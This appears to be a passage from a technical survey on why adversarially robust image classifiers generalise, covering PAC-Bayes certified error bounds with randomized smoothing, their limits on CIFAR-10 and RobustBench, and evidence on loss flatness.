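Here $p$ is a lower limit on the probability of the predicted class, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $R=0.5$, the network must predict that class for at least 84% of the noisy copies.

The procedure draws several sets of weights and counts how often a training image is misclassified or fails this test. The PAC-Bayes theorem turns the count into an upper bound on the error for new images. For example, if 40% of the 50,000 training images fail and the divergence from the prior is about 490, the bound is about 47%, ignoring small corrections for sampling.

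Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues obtained limits below 100% for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, only slightly above the certified error on test images. The generalisation gap was similar for the two networks, even though the CIFAR-10 network had 41 million parameters and the MNIST network 4.8 million. The researchers take this as evidence that the divergence measures complexity better than the number of parameters does, but the two networks also learned different tasks.

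The CIFAR-10 result depends on a prior learned from data. The trained network did no better than guessing when the prior was chosen before seeing any data. The divergence therefore measures only how far later training moves the network from an already useful one, and does not explain why that earlier network generalises. Training and certification on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

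These guarantees also do not cover the networks on RobustBench's main leaderboard, which have fixed weights and no smoothing. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value has an l2 length of 1.74. To certify a change of that size with $\sigma=0.5$, a network would have to give the same answer for about 99.97% of an image's noisy copies, which it is likely to do for few images.

*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) obtains non-vacuous bounds, but only for the average error over a distribution of changes rather than the worst case. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) works with trained networks as they are, which would remove one obstacle, but it bounds only ordinary test error.

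### Flatness of the loss

Another explanation is that robust networks generalise well when their loss is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect it. Adversarial weight perturbation, which trains for flatness, greatly reduces robust overfitting, but this does not show that flatness predicts the gap between robust training and test error.

Kim and colleagues found little relation between flatness and the generalisation gap. A measure of how much the loss rises under adversarial changes to the weights had a correlation of −0.07 with the gap on clean images and −0.22 with the gap on attacked ones, so networks with sharper losses tended to have slightly smaller gaps. One flatness measure had a correlation of 0.59, mainly because it separated robust networks from non-robust ones. Weight perturbation may therefore help for reasons that these measures don't capture.

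Newer work combines flatness with other quantities. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) proposes a measure that uses the weights and the curvature of the loss. *S2O* (2026) starts from the PAC-Bayes robust bounds and uses second-order statistics of the weights, such as how they vary together, to improve adversarial training. A vacuous bound can still guide such a method, because training only requires information about which changes to the weights would lower the bound.
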